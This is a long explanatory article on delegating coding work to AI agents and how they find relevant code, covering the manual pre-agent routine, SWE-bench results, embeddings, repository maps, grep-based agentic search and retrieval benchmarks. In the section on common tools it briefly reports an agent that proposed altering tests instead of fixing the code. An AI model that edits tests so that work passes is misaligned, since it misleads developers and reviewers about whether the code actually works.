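# Delegating software research and implementation to AI agents

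## What did developers have to do before agents could find their own context?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches a project's files, edits them, runs commands, and uses the results of each action to choose the next. Developers delegate software work by giving the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug or working out which library to adopt, and then judging the finished change or answer it returns. They began doing this in large numbers only in 2025. Before that, they already used language models to write a good deal of code, but they had to find the relevant files, give them to the model, and put its answer back into the project themselves.

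Software teams keep each project in a repository, which holds its files and their history of changes. Someone who finds a fault files an issue, a written report of what goes wrong. A developer then writes a patch, a list of lines to delete and add, and submits it as a pull request. Other people check this proposed change before they merge it into the main version. Most well-kept projects also have a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. A good fix makes a failing test pass and leaves the others passing.

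These projects are large. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on 2,294 real issues from 12 popular Python projects. The average codebase in the collection has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting test code.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of one. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. In a chat, that means the user's instructions, any code the user has pasted, and the model's earlier replies. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. Apart from its context, the model can use only what it learned in training, which for code means common idioms and popular public libraries as they stood when the training data ended.

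A whole project rarely fits in a model's context window. In *De-Hallucinator*, Eghbali and Pradel (2024) sampled 50 Python projects and found that they averaged 488,635 tokens, at a time when OpenAI's models could take between 4,000 and 128,000. Windows soon grew, and according to a Google chart reproduced by the technology writer Drew Breunig, Gemini 1.5 Pro could take a million tokens, or over 30,000 lines of code. That is still less than a tenth of the average codebase in SWE-bench.

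### What a model does without the code

Eghbali and Pradel give the example of a developer writing a function that should return the documents most relevant to a keyword. The project already has a function, `relevance`, that measures this, but it is in another file. A model given only the open file instead sorts the documents by `x.score`, an attribute that doesn't exist anywhere in the project, so the plausible-looking code fails when it runs.

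Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. Eghbali and Pradel had a model complete 50 functions from real projects, and in 22 of them it omitted or got wrong at least one call to existing code. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, so the exact share means little now. But larger models have the same problem, because training on other people's code can't teach a model the name of a function in a private file.

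Most real code depends on its surroundings in this way. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 73.8% of functions in 500 Python projects use something else defined in the same project. When GPT-3.5 had to write such functions from a description alone, 10.84% passed their tests. Pasting in the code above the function from the same file raised this to 36.24%.

Developers could go wrong by pasting too much code into a prompt as well as too little. Even when Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the code of every function it needed, it failed more than half of their full set of tasks. In one failure, it called an invented function, `create_connection`, although the correct one, `connect`, appeared several hundred lines earlier in the same prompt. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists both missing information and overly long, noisy prompts among the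 causes of such errors.

In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), about 30,700 people answered a question about the challenges of using AI tools at work. Of these, 63.3% chose the tools' lack of context, and only distrust of the output was chosen more often, at 66.2%. Stack Overflow's *Where developers feel AI coding tools are working* (2024) explains that the missing context included a company's internal architecture and institutional knowledge as well as its code.

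### One bug, fixed by hand

One example is an issue in SWE-bench about Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from comments in code. Its `napoleon_use_param` setting changes how it lays out a function's parameters, and a user reported that the "Other Parameters" section came out wrong with the setting on. The fix belongs in a single function.

Suppose a developer in 2024 took this bug to a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. They would have followed roughly the routine that the programmer Simon Willison describes in *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code* (2025), written after more than two years of working with these models.

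The developer first had to choose which files to include. The user who reported the Sphinx bug had included the code they suspected, so the right file, `docstring.py`, was easy to find, but many issues give no such lead. The developer then had to decide how much of the file to paste. Pasting only the suspect function would have kept the prompt short, but the file also contained a neighbouring function for ordinary parameters that already handled the setting correctly, which a model could copy. In SWE-bench, the prompt with the whole file was 1,558 lines long, or nearly 21,000 tokens.

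Developers then had to write the instructions. Willison treats the model as "a digital intern" and tells it exactly what to type. For one of his own functions, he specified the name, the arguments, the return value and the errors it should raise. For the Sphinx bug, the key instruction was to leave the layout unchanged when the setting is off. A developer who only pasted the issue text would have left that out, because the complaint was about what happens when the setting is on.

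The developer read the answer before using it. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for their benchmark, got this task wrong. It edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A developer who knew why the setting existed might have noticed the error, but checking only that "Other Parameters" now looked right would not have revealed it.

Developers had to copy the edit back into the file. This was clerical work, but it took some care because a chat model might return a fragment and leave them to work out which lines it replaced. Software did this badly. When Claude 2 wrote patches for SWE-bench from files that a keyword search had found, the standard patch program could apply only 43% of them.

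The developer then had to choose which tests to run, and run them. SWE-Llama's patch might have passed a test of the reported case alone, but a test that builds the documentation with the setting off exposed the mistake immediately.

So the developer pasted the error message into the chat and asked for another attempt. The developer had to judge whether the patch, the test or the local installation was at fault, and how much of the output the model needed to see. After a few rounds, the developer also had to decide whether to continue the chat, because a long conversation fills the context with failed attempts. When a chat stops being useful, Willison often starts an empty one, which means supplying the relevant context again.

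These judgements were all quick, and most were easy for a simple bug. But the model could make hardly any of them, because it saw only what the developer had pasted and couldn't run anything. Honeycomb's *How I Code With LLMs These Days*, by another developer who copied and pasted from Claude's web page, attributes most of the model's mistakes to context that the developer had failed to provide.

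### How much the choice of files was worth

Jimenez and colleagues measured the first of those steps using 2023 models. Each model received an issue, some files from the repository and a request for a patch. It could not run the code or look at anything else.

In the first setting, a standard keyword search algorithm called BM25 chose the files. It scores each file by how often the issue's words occur in it, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the file's length. The researchers filled the prompt with as many of the top-scoring files as would fit. In the second setting, which they named the oracle, the prompt held the files that the real fix had edited. They also tried a version of the oracle that kept only the edited lines and 15 lines on either side.

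| What Claude 2 could read | Average share of the edited files present | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, up to 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 1.96% |
| Keyword search, up to 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 1.87% |
| Keyword search, up to 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 1.22% |
| The files that the real fix edited | all, by design | 4.8% |
| The same files, trimmed to the edited lines | all, by design | 5.9% |

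Claude 2 resolved about two and a half times as many issues when given the right files as it did with its best keyword search, partly because the search at 27,000 tokens returned none of the needed files in almost half of the cases. The first three rows show that as the limit rose, the search found more of the right files but the model solved fewer issues, because the extra room also let in code unrelated to the bug. Choosing files well therefore meant leaving out irrelevant code as well as including the right files.

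The comparison is not a clean measure of context. The oracle prompt also gives away where the change belongs, which, as Jimenez and colleagues point out, an engineer may not know in advance. In the other direction, it leaves out files that one has to read but not edit. (Researchers later found faults in SWE-bench itself, but both settings used the same issues and the same tests.)

The bottom rows matter more for judging what people could reasonably delegate in 2023. Claude 2 failed on about 94% of the issues even when it was given the right files with most of the irrelevant lines removed, so better search alone could not have made these models agents worth delegating to. Some of the failures were clerical, since nearly a third of Claude 2's patches would not apply even in the trimmed setting. Others looked like the Sphinx mistake, which a single test run would have revealed if the model had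 been able to run one. A later model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 9.4% of the issues with the trimmed files.

The two settings have stayed in use longer than the models first tested with them. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making existing code run faster, still supplies either BM25 results or the files that the developer's patch changed, though it also has an agentic setting.

### From autocomplete to agents

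Copying and pasting code into a chat assistant was a stage between autocomplete and agents. The first widely used tool didn't require it. *Introducing GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2021) presented an autocomplete that took its context from the code the developer was working on and suggested whole lines or functions. Developers didn't have to choose files, but they couldn't ask for anything much larger than a function. Chat assistants removed that limit. Developers could now ask for an explanation, a design or a fix across several files, as long as they pasted the files in.

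Toolmakers then automated some of the pasting. By March 2025, according to Willison, Cursor and Copilot automatically added material from the editor session, and Claude could import code directly from a GitHub repository. Other tools selected material using repository maps or embeddings. Willison still mostly used the plain chat window, because there he could tell exactly what was in the model's context.

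Eric Provencher, whom the *Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast* interviewed as the founder of the Mac application Repo Prompt, recalls in *Repo Prompt's Next Chapter* (2026) that he sent out his first build on 16 July 2024, to testers who had come from a Reddit post about automating copy-pasting. At the time, Cursor limited models to 32,000 tokens, and the separate models that applied edits broke down on files longer than a few hundred lines. As he remembers it, the best option was to give the model its context by hand and copy the results back manually. He built Repo Prompt to help with both tasks.

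The method became worthwhile with a stronger model, o1 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2024. It was slow and could not check its own work, but in Provencher's experience it reliably handled far more context than its predecessors and could solve very hard problems in one go if he supplied enough context. The hours that a developer spent on choosing files were now more useful because o1 Pro could use good context, most of which Claude 2 had wasted.

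A few weeks later, in February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced an agent that could search and read code, edit files, and write and run tests from the developer's terminal. Accounts of how well it worked differ a good deal. Anthropic wrote that in early testing it completed tasks in a single pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes by hand. Provencher remembers it as a way to waste money, with a model that could barely edit a few files before it wreaked havoc. Willison used it that March to build a web page listing the history of his small tools. The work took 17 minutes and a handful of corrections, and cost 61 cents. When the page went live, he noticed that his site was deploying twice. The documentation didn't explain why, but he followed a hunch and found the cause in GitHub's settings.

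These reports don't necessarily conflict. Willison wanted two new scripts, while Provencher was maintaining a large application, where an agent could break much more. Provencher was also selling an alternative to the tool Anthropic was selling.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a coding agent in May 2025. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) noted that the model behind the original Copilot had also been called Codex. The new agent worked alone on a copy of the repository in the cloud, usually for 1 to 30 minutes, then returned a set of changes and the logs of its test runs. In this first version, the user could not correct it while it worked.

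By May 2026 Provencher thought that models found their way around a codebase very well with little guidance. He still held that they settle on a solution after reading only a small fraction of it, and that well-chosen context, which for most problems fits into about 120,000 tokens, gives better designs and reviews. An agent inside Repo Prompt now chooses that context. He offers no measurements to support this view, and Repo Prompt is his own product. His account of the business is more credible because it goes against his interest. He was struggling to persuade people to pay $15 a month for better results when they could prompt an agent that "just works". He accepted a job at OpenAI and made the application free.

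### Assistance and delegation

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compares copilots, which help a developer but "are not in command", with agents, which can take the same actions as a developer once they have a description of the task. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes each with Copilot and OpenHands, an open-source agent, on tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone. The researchers report that with the agent, task correctness rose by 35% on average and participants put in about half the effort, measured by their time. Much of the saving came from the agent setting up the software environment and debugging its own code, the last steps of the manual routine. However, participants had trouble understanding what the agent had done. The sample is small, and some of the researchers worked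 for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so the figures are best treated as preliminary.

Assistance and delegation differ more in how a person works than in which product they use. In assistance, the person picks the context and applies each edit, whereas in delegation they state a goal and judge the result. Willison moved from delegation towards assistance in a single afternoon with Claude Code. He never looked at the code of the first script, but when the agent started to change how his website was published, he watched it closely because he did not know that area and wanted to catch invented details.

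A developer using an AI assistant sees every edit because they have to apply it themselves. Delegation removes that step, so there is no guarantee that anybody has read the code. OpenAI told the first users of Codex that they still had to review and validate everything it wrote before using it. If someone had delegated the Sphinx bug, nobody would have needed to find `docstring.py` or paste an error message. But somebody would still have needed to know that the layout must not change when the setting was off, and either say so in the goal, check the result for it, or be sure that a test covered it.

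## How does an agent find the code it needs?

Someone who delegates a bug fix may not know which file contains the bug, so the tool has to find the file. Toolmakers first tried fixed retrieval, in which an algorithm, such as the keyword search in SWE-bench, selects code before the model starts. Most coding agents now rely on agentic search, in which the model runs a search, reads the results and uses them to choose the next search. Developers still disagree about how much agents need the older retrieval methods.

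### Embeddings

A keyword search misses code that uses different words from the query. A search that uses embeddings can find such code. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network is trained to produce vectors that point in similar directions for texts with similar meanings.

To build an index, a program cuts the project's files into chunks and computes a vector for each one. The documentation of OpenMC, a program for simulating radiation, describes a simple version. It splits files into windows of about 1,000 characters, with a 25% overlap, and turns every window into 384 numbers. When a query arrives, the same network turns that into a vector too. Most such systems then rank the chunks by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

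cosine(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the query's vector, c is the chunk's, and |q| and |c| are their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with two numbers per vector, a query at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, against a chunk at (4, 3), and 15/25, or 0.6, against a chunk at (5, 0). In fixed retrieval, the program puts the few highest-scoring chunks into the prompt, and the model has to work with those.

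Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its documentation page *Semantic & agentic search* gives an example in which a semantic search for "where do we handle authentication?" can find the file `middleware/session.ts`, even though the word "authentication" never appears in it.

Each step can go wrong. A window of 1,000 characters may end in the middle of a function and separate a condition from the code it controls. *Why I'm Against Claude Code's Grep-Only Retrieval?*, by Zilliz, a company that sells a vector database, describes the common remedy of using a parser to split code between functions and classes. The chunks are then complete, but a function's chunk still doesn't show where the rest of the project calls it.

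The index also describes the code as it was when the program last read it. OpenMC's users have to rebuild theirs after downloading new code or switching branches. Every five minutes, Cursor compares a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file's contents, with an earlier copy and processes only the files that changed. That is quick enough for most people, but an agent can edit several files in that time and then search for code it has just written, before the index includes it.

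Relevant code is harder to find when it doesn't resemble the query. A bug report, for example, describes a symptom, but the cause may be in code about something else. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, warns that embedding search can be inaccurate when finding the answer takes several jumps through the codebase, as in tracing a program's execution path. It adds that retrieving the wrong chunks of code can do harm, because an agent may give them too much weight.

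### Repository maps

A repository map uses the links between files instead of the similarity of their text. *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) describes how Aider, an open-source coding tool, built one for GPT-4. In its example, GPT-4 is asked to make a class called `Foo` write its messages through the project's own logging system, `BarLog`. The model needs the full code of `Foo` but only enough information about `BarLog` to call it. The map therefore lists files with their most important classes and functions, including the arguments each function takes, and leaves out most of the code inside them.

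Aider first runs a parser called tree-sitter over every file to extract the symbols, meaning the names of functions, classes and variables, and to record where the project defines and uses each one. It then builds a graph in which each file is a node, and links files that depend on each other. An algorithm ranks the files using these links. docs.rs' *repo-mapper*, which documents a reimplementation of Aider's map, identifies it as personalised PageRank, a variant of the method that Google first used to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score of a file f is:

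score(f) = (1 − d) × start(f) + d × Σ score(g) × share(g, f)

The sum runs over every file g that refers to f, and share(g, f) is the fraction of g's references that go to f. A file therefore scores well when other high-scoring files refer to it. The constant d is usually 0.85, and start(f) is the file's share of a fixed starting weight. In the personalised variant, that weight goes to the files the user is working on, so the code those files depend on moves up the list. The program applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

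The map then has to fit a token budget, which was 1,000 tokens by default. The reimplementation takes definitions in rank order and uses a binary search to find the largest set that fits.

A thousand-token map can show only a small part of a large project. It leaves out function bodies, so a bug inside a function doesn't appear on it. The parser also misses links that exist only when the program runs, such as a call to a function whose name the program reads from a settings file. In 2023 Aider still relied on the user to name the files that needed changing, but GPT-4 could do some of the searching by asking to see other files it had noticed on the map, which Aider then added to the chat.

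### The agent loop

An agent takes that step many times over. The loop is short enough to write out in full:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + goal

repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop and return output
    if the harness permits the call:
        result = run the tool
    else:
        result = an error message
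    add result to context, shortened if it is long
```

The model only writes text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as a text search and the words to look for. The harness, the software around the model, reads the call and runs it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists the checks the harness makes before running a call: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user must approve, and whether the file is inside the project.

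Nothing in this code tells the agent how to search. The strategy comes from the model, which has the results of every earlier step in its context when it writes the next call. This also means that a careless search costs something for the rest of the session, because its output stays in the context. Raschka's own small agent clips long outputs and removes repeated copies of the same file for that reason. (Longer tasks need stronger measures, such as summarising the history.)

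Most agents also begin with a little fixed context. Raschka's harness collects the current branch, recent changes and the project's instruction files before the first call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that Claude Code loads its standing instructions at the start and lets the agent find the rest as needed.

### The usual tools

An agent in an unfamiliar project often starts by listing files, sometimes with a pattern such as `*test*.py`. It can learn a lot from file names and folders. In Anthropic's example, a file called `test_utils.py` probably has a different purpose in a `tests` folder than in `src/core_logic`.

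Agents find most of the remaining code through text search. The standard program is grep, which prints every line that matches a pattern, and many agents use a faster equivalent called ripgrep. *Why Coding Agents Still Use grep as Their Search Backbone*, a survey of six products, notes that OpenAI's built-in instructions for Codex tell the model to prefer ripgrep. The results usually give file names and line numbers, so the agent can read 50 lines around a match instead of an entire 2,000-line file.

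A text search for `open` also finds the word in comments and in the names of unrelated functions. Language servers, the programs editors use to analyse code as a person types, avoid this problem. An agent can ask one for the definition of a function or for every place that uses the function. According to the survey, agents treat language servers as an extra because each programming language needs separate set-up, and because a server may return an error or nothing when a library is missing or the code is half edited, as it often is while an agent is working. Claude Code gained language-server support in December 2025, but one user quoted in the survey had not yet seen the agent use it.

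Version history gives the agent information that the current files lack. The agent can look up who last changed a line, when, and what explanation they gave, which is useful when someone reports that something "stopped working last week".

The agent can also run code. In *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, O'Mahony (2025) assembled an agent piece by piece, and the first tool he added ran the project's tests. When he told the agent that something wasn't working, it could then run the tests, find the failures and suggest a fix. It sometimes suggested changing the tests instead of the code, so he wrote instructions telling it not to.

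He later added a tool that fetches current documentation for software libraries, and a web search for obscure error messages. Both put text written by strangers into the agent's context, which is useful but also a security risk.

### A vague bug report

Suppose an online shop's support team files an issue that reads only "Some customers lose their discount at checkout." The token counts in this example are illustrative, but the order of the steps is typical.

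| What the agent does | What it gets back | Tokens in context |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | Instructions, tool descriptions and the issue | 6,000 |
| Lists the main folders | `src`, `tests`, `emails`, `translations` and others | 6,400 |
| Searches every file for `discount` | 340 lines in 71 files, which the harness cuts to the first 100 | 9,900 |
| Searches `src` for functions with `discount` in their names | Five functions, including `apply_discount` in `pricing.py` | 10,100 |
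| Reads `apply_discount` | Code that charges the full price once a discount has expired | 11,000 |
| Runs a check on a discount that expires later today in another time zone | The correct, reduced price | 11,700 |
| Searches for calls to `apply_discount` | Three calls, in `basket.py`, `checkout.py` and `shipping.py` | 11,900 |
| Reads the code around each call | In `shipping.py`, a call that leaves out the discount code | 13,700 |
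| Reads the test for `shipping.py` | A change of address for an order without a discount | 14,800 |
| Writes and runs a test with a £100 order, 10% off, £5 delivery and a new address | A failure: the total should be £95 but is £105 | 15,600 |

After reading `apply_discount`, the agent first guessed, wrongly, that the shop compared expiry times without allowing for time zones, so that some discounts ended a few hours early. That would have explained why only some customers complained. A chat model that saw only this function might well have changed the time comparison unnecessarily. The agent instead ran a check, which showed that the function handled time zones properly, so it looked at the code that calls the function. The customers who lost their discounts were those who changed their delivery address at the last moment.

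An embedding search for the issue's text would probably have returned `apply_discount`, which has no bug, and might well have ranked the code for changing an address far below it. A repository map would have shown that `shipping.py` uses `pricing.py`, but not that one call leaves out an argument. The agent had to find `apply_discount` before it could know that its callers were worth reading.

The search used 95,500 tokens in total, although its final context holds only 15,600, because the model made nine calls and the harness sent the whole context so far each time. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token total, but a search with many small steps still costs more than sending its final context once.

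### The case against indexes

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a May 2025 interview for Latent Space's *Claude Code* that early versions used RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which means fetching text and adding it to a model's prompt. The text came from an index of the codebase made with an off-the-shelf product from Voyage, which sells embedding models. This worked "pretty well", but the team tried several other kinds of search and settled on letting the model use ordinary file matching and grep as often as it needed, which Cherny said outperformed everything else "by a lot".

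When the interviewers asked which benchmark showed this, he said there were some internal ones but that it was "mostly vibes". In a short post quoted on Vadim's blog, he wrote more cautiously that agentic search "generally works better". His testimony is useful because he had built both, but nobody outside the company can check it.

Cherny gave two practical reasons, independent of any benchmark, for avoiding an index: it drifts out of step with the code, and storing it gives attackers another place to look for a company's private code. He accepted that agentic search takes more time and tokens. A developer at Cline, which makes another coding agent, goes further in jxnl.co's *Why I stopped using RAG for coding agents and you should too* (2025) and advises every coding-agent company against RAG. The article argues that code has a logical structure, which an agent can follow directly.

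Zilliz takes the opposite view, arguing that grep wastes tokens and misses any code that uses a different name for the same thing. In its article, an employee watches Claude Code search for five minutes before it finds the right 10 lines among 500 lines of irrelevant matches. Zilliz claims that its own add-on for Claude Code cuts token use by more than 40% while finding at least as much of the needed code. Zilliz ran the tests itself and sells the kind of database that the add-on uses.

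The objection about names holds for a single search, which can miss code that uses a different word. An agent that finds nothing under `discount` can try `voucher` or `promo`, but only if it suspects that something is missing. A search that returns 20 matches gives no sign that the relevant code uses another name. *Why Coding Agents Still Use grep as Their Search Backbone* seems to understate this problem when it calls grep's failures benign because they consist of extra matches, which a model can filter out.

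CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes an engineer's test that gives some evidence about token use. It appeared on the website of CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix nine real Kubernetes bugs three times each, with different ways of accessing the code.

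| What the agent could use | Average time | Model calls | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An index only | 1 min 16 s | 4 | 187,000 |
| The index first, then local files | 2 min 25 s | 8 | 264,000 |
| Text search and local files | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 189,000 |

The index roughly halved the time but saved almost no tokens. The agent made fewer calls, but each brought in enough extra text to offset the saving. Nine bugs are too few to be conclusive, and the index combined keyword search with embeddings, so this was not a test of Zilliz's product. Still, it seems that not every index delivers a 40% saving.

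Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 questions, using their own harness as well as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Grep was generally more accurate, but the questions were about old conversations rather than code, and the scores depended heavily on the harness. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) points out that most comparisons set one whole product against another, so a difference may come from the prompt or the tools as easily as from the index. That study instead turned an index on and off inside a single harness. The index records which functions call which, as well as words and meanings. The study concludes that the index at least did not make the agent worse.

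### Giving the agent an index as well

Much of the disagreement over RAG is about what the term means. *Is RAG dead?* (hamel.dev, 2025) points out that agentic search also retrieves context for a model, and that the attacks on RAG were aimed at naive vector search. An agent can also use an embedding index as one of its tools, querying it as often as it needs, instead of having the index choose the context before the model starts.

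According to Cursor's documentation, its agent uses grep when the user mentions an exact name. For a question such as "How does our app handle failed payments?", the agent first searches by meaning and then uses grep to fill in the details. *Semantic Code Search* (partiaga, 2026) describes a similar search by meaning that GitLab provides to the agent in its chat.

Three of Cursor's developers tested the index in *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, 2025). They gave agents questions with known answers about codebases, and accuracy was 12.5% higher on average with both kinds of search than without the index. The gain ranged from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. They also ran an experiment on users, giving one group's agent the index and the other's only tools like grep. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code with the index, and 2.6% more in projects with at least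 1,000 files. Requests that showed dissatisfaction rose by 2.2% without it.

Cursor sells the product. It also trained its own embedding model on records of agents' past searches, so an off-the-shelf index might do worse. But the experiment on users is better evidence than Cherny's impression or Zilliz's claim, because both groups used the same model. The effect on everyday work was small, partly because many requests need no search. The experiment supports only the combination of grep and an index, since every agent in the comparison had grep.

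Even this advantage may shrink as models improve. In *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of newer models noticed that the agent never seemed to use the index. The reply was that the agent now relied mainly on grep and reading files, especially with newer models tuned for that kind of search. According to the reply, this was often faster and more accurate for a project of about 250 files, and the index still helped with retrieval, though it didn't explain how.

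The clearest reason to keep an index is the size of the codebase. Another is that many agents work on the same code. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Kuba Rogut, an engineer at turbopuffer, described embeddings as "cached compute". Building the index does part of the work of understanding the code once, so each new agent needn't repeat it. Turbopuffer has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells vector search to customers including Cursor, but the reasoning is sound as long as agents search the code much more often than it changes.

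Searching also takes time. Cognition found that its agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context, so it trained small, fast models to do the searching, and it also sells these models. An index is therefore not the only way to reduce search time.

Text search becomes slow in very large repositories. *Why Coding Agents Still Use grep as Their Search Backbone* reports that Cursor has seen single ripgrep searches take more than 15 seconds. *Fast regex search* (Marti, 2026) describes indexes that speed up exact search. The classic design records which files contain each sequence of three characters. A search for `Payment` then opens only the files that contain all of its sequences (`Pay`, `aym`, `yme` and so on) and checks them for the full word. Such an index has to be more up to date than one made of embeddings, because an agent that can't find a line it has just written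 may keep searching.

Better search won't help an agent that believes it has already found the fix. In the Kubernetes test, all three set-ups repaired the central fault in one bug but missed changes needed in another file, `proxier.go`. On a different bug, both agents with access to the local files found a partial fix already in the code and stopped without looking for the second change that was needed.

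## How often do agents find the right context?

To measure how often agents miss relevant code, as they did in the Kubernetes test, researchers must first decide which code a task needs. They call this code the gold context and compare it with the code an agent read or relied on.

Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent found. Precision is the share of the found code that the task needed. Suppose a fix depends on 10 blocks of code, such as functions or classes, and the agent reads 20 blocks, of which 6 are among those 10:

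recall = 6 / 10 = 0.6

precision = 6 / 20 = 0.3

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4

F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that read the entire repository would have perfect recall but an F1 near zero, because almost nothing it read would be relevant.

F1 treats a missed block and a useless block as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, tested five models as a cheap way to pick files for another model to work on. They argue that coverage matters most when the second model can still search for other files, while F1 and exact matches matter when it can see only the files it receives.

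### Measuring agents against annotated code

*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers took the tasks from four existing benchmarks and favoured those that few agents had solved or whose fixes touched scattered files, so the scores reflect performance on hard tasks rather than typical ones.

Experienced developers marked the gold context, spending an average of 40 minutes on each task. They started from the real fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on. GPT-5 then tried five times to write a working patch from the marked code alone. If at least one patch passed the project's tests, a second annotator removed any code that seemed unnecessary. If all five failed, up to two more annotators traced the code from scratch and the group agreed on a final version, so some gold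 contexts may never have passed the check. The final gold contexts average four files and about 460 lines per task.

A different but equally correct fix might depend on different code. In the 82 tasks checked that had two working patches, the gold contexts for the two patches overlapped by 95%.

Each agent then worked on the tasks in its usual way. Before submitting a patch, it had to list the code it considered essential. The recall and precision scores measure how closely this list matches the gold context. The researchers ran GPT-5 in five harnesses on a subset of 500 tasks.

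| Harness | Main way of finding code | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Plain shell commands | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Embeddings | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special file-browsing tools | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file-browsing tools | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 49.0% |
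| Prometheus | A graph of the repository | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 51.2% |

(The F1 column averages the F1 of each task, so it doesn't follow from the two columns before it.)

The plain shell agent had the best file-level F1 by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that the other harnesses may be over-engineered and cite "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple, general methods tend to beat hand-built ones as computing power grows.

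That is a fair claim about F1, but people delegate a bug to get it fixed. Prometheus fixed the most, even though on average only a third of the files it listed were in the gold context. All three harnesses with higher file recall than the shell agent also resolved more issues, and Agentless, which had the lowest recall, resolved the fewest. Missing a file seems to have done more harm than listing an unnecessary one.

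This evidence is weak too. Prometheus leads the shell agent by 20 issues out of 500, which could be chance, and the pattern doesn't hold for individual lines, where the shell agent had the highest recall of the five. The table isn't enough to tell whether elaborate harnesses are worth building, but it suggests that file-level F1 is a poor way to choose one.

### Code that agents read and then leave out

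The researchers also ran four models in the plain shell harness.

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Rounds of reading | Lines per round | Needed code read but left off the list | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 5.9 | 119 | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 14.4 | 30 | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 7.6 | 26 | 43.1% | 36.4% |
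| Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 22.2 | 12 | 43.5% | 40.2% |

Even GPT-5 listed only about 60% of the needed lines. Gemini was the most precise but resolved the fewest issues, which again suggests that omitting needed code does more harm than including unneeded code. This isn't proof, because the comparison covers only four models and they differ in ability.

When Gemini and Devstral listed the code they had used, they omitted more than 40% of the needed code they had read. *ContextBench* presents this as a failure to use what the agents had found. If so, better search would not help, because the agents had already found the code. But the lists are the agents' own accounts, and an omitted function had still been in the model's context and may have shaped the patch.

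One failure that the researchers traced by hand is more convincing. Django, a framework for building websites, was ignoring a time-zone setting on several kinds of database. OpenHands searched for the name of an SQL function that only MySQL uses, so the search led it to the MySQL code. It fixed only that code, although it had seen the SQLite and Oracle folders in a file listing and had even reproduced the bug in SQLite.

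In another case, Prometheus was working on Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. It read a class's methods for getting and setting values but not its constructor, the method that creates objects of that class. Its patch passed the constructor an unsupported kind of input, and 26 tests failed. File-level recall doesn't capture this error because the agent had opened the right file.

### When the needed file doesn't resemble the request

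A bug report or the output of a failing test may share hardly any words with the code that caused the problem. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, July 2026) therefore defines a relevant file as one the agent needs to read next, whether or not it resembles the request. It has four search tasks, built from the records of 25 public repositories.

| What the agent starts with | What it has to find | Samples |
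|---|---|---|
| A description of a code change | The tests that belong with it | 106 |
| A reviewer's comment and the file it is about | Other files needed to act on the comment | 80 |
| The output of a failing test | The source file that caused the failure | 101 |
| One edit | Other files that the edit affects | 58 |

Qin and Xie logged agents on the first three tasks. GPT-5.4-mini touched none of the needed files on 35.2% of the samples. Codex missed them all on 27.2% with GPT-5.4 and on 29.3% with GPT-5.5. The agents searched little, with only three to seven file events logged per sample. When an agent reached a needed file, it usually did so on its second or third step. Many of the misses may therefore have come from stopping early, though some may be harmless, because the labels don't cover every file that could have helped.

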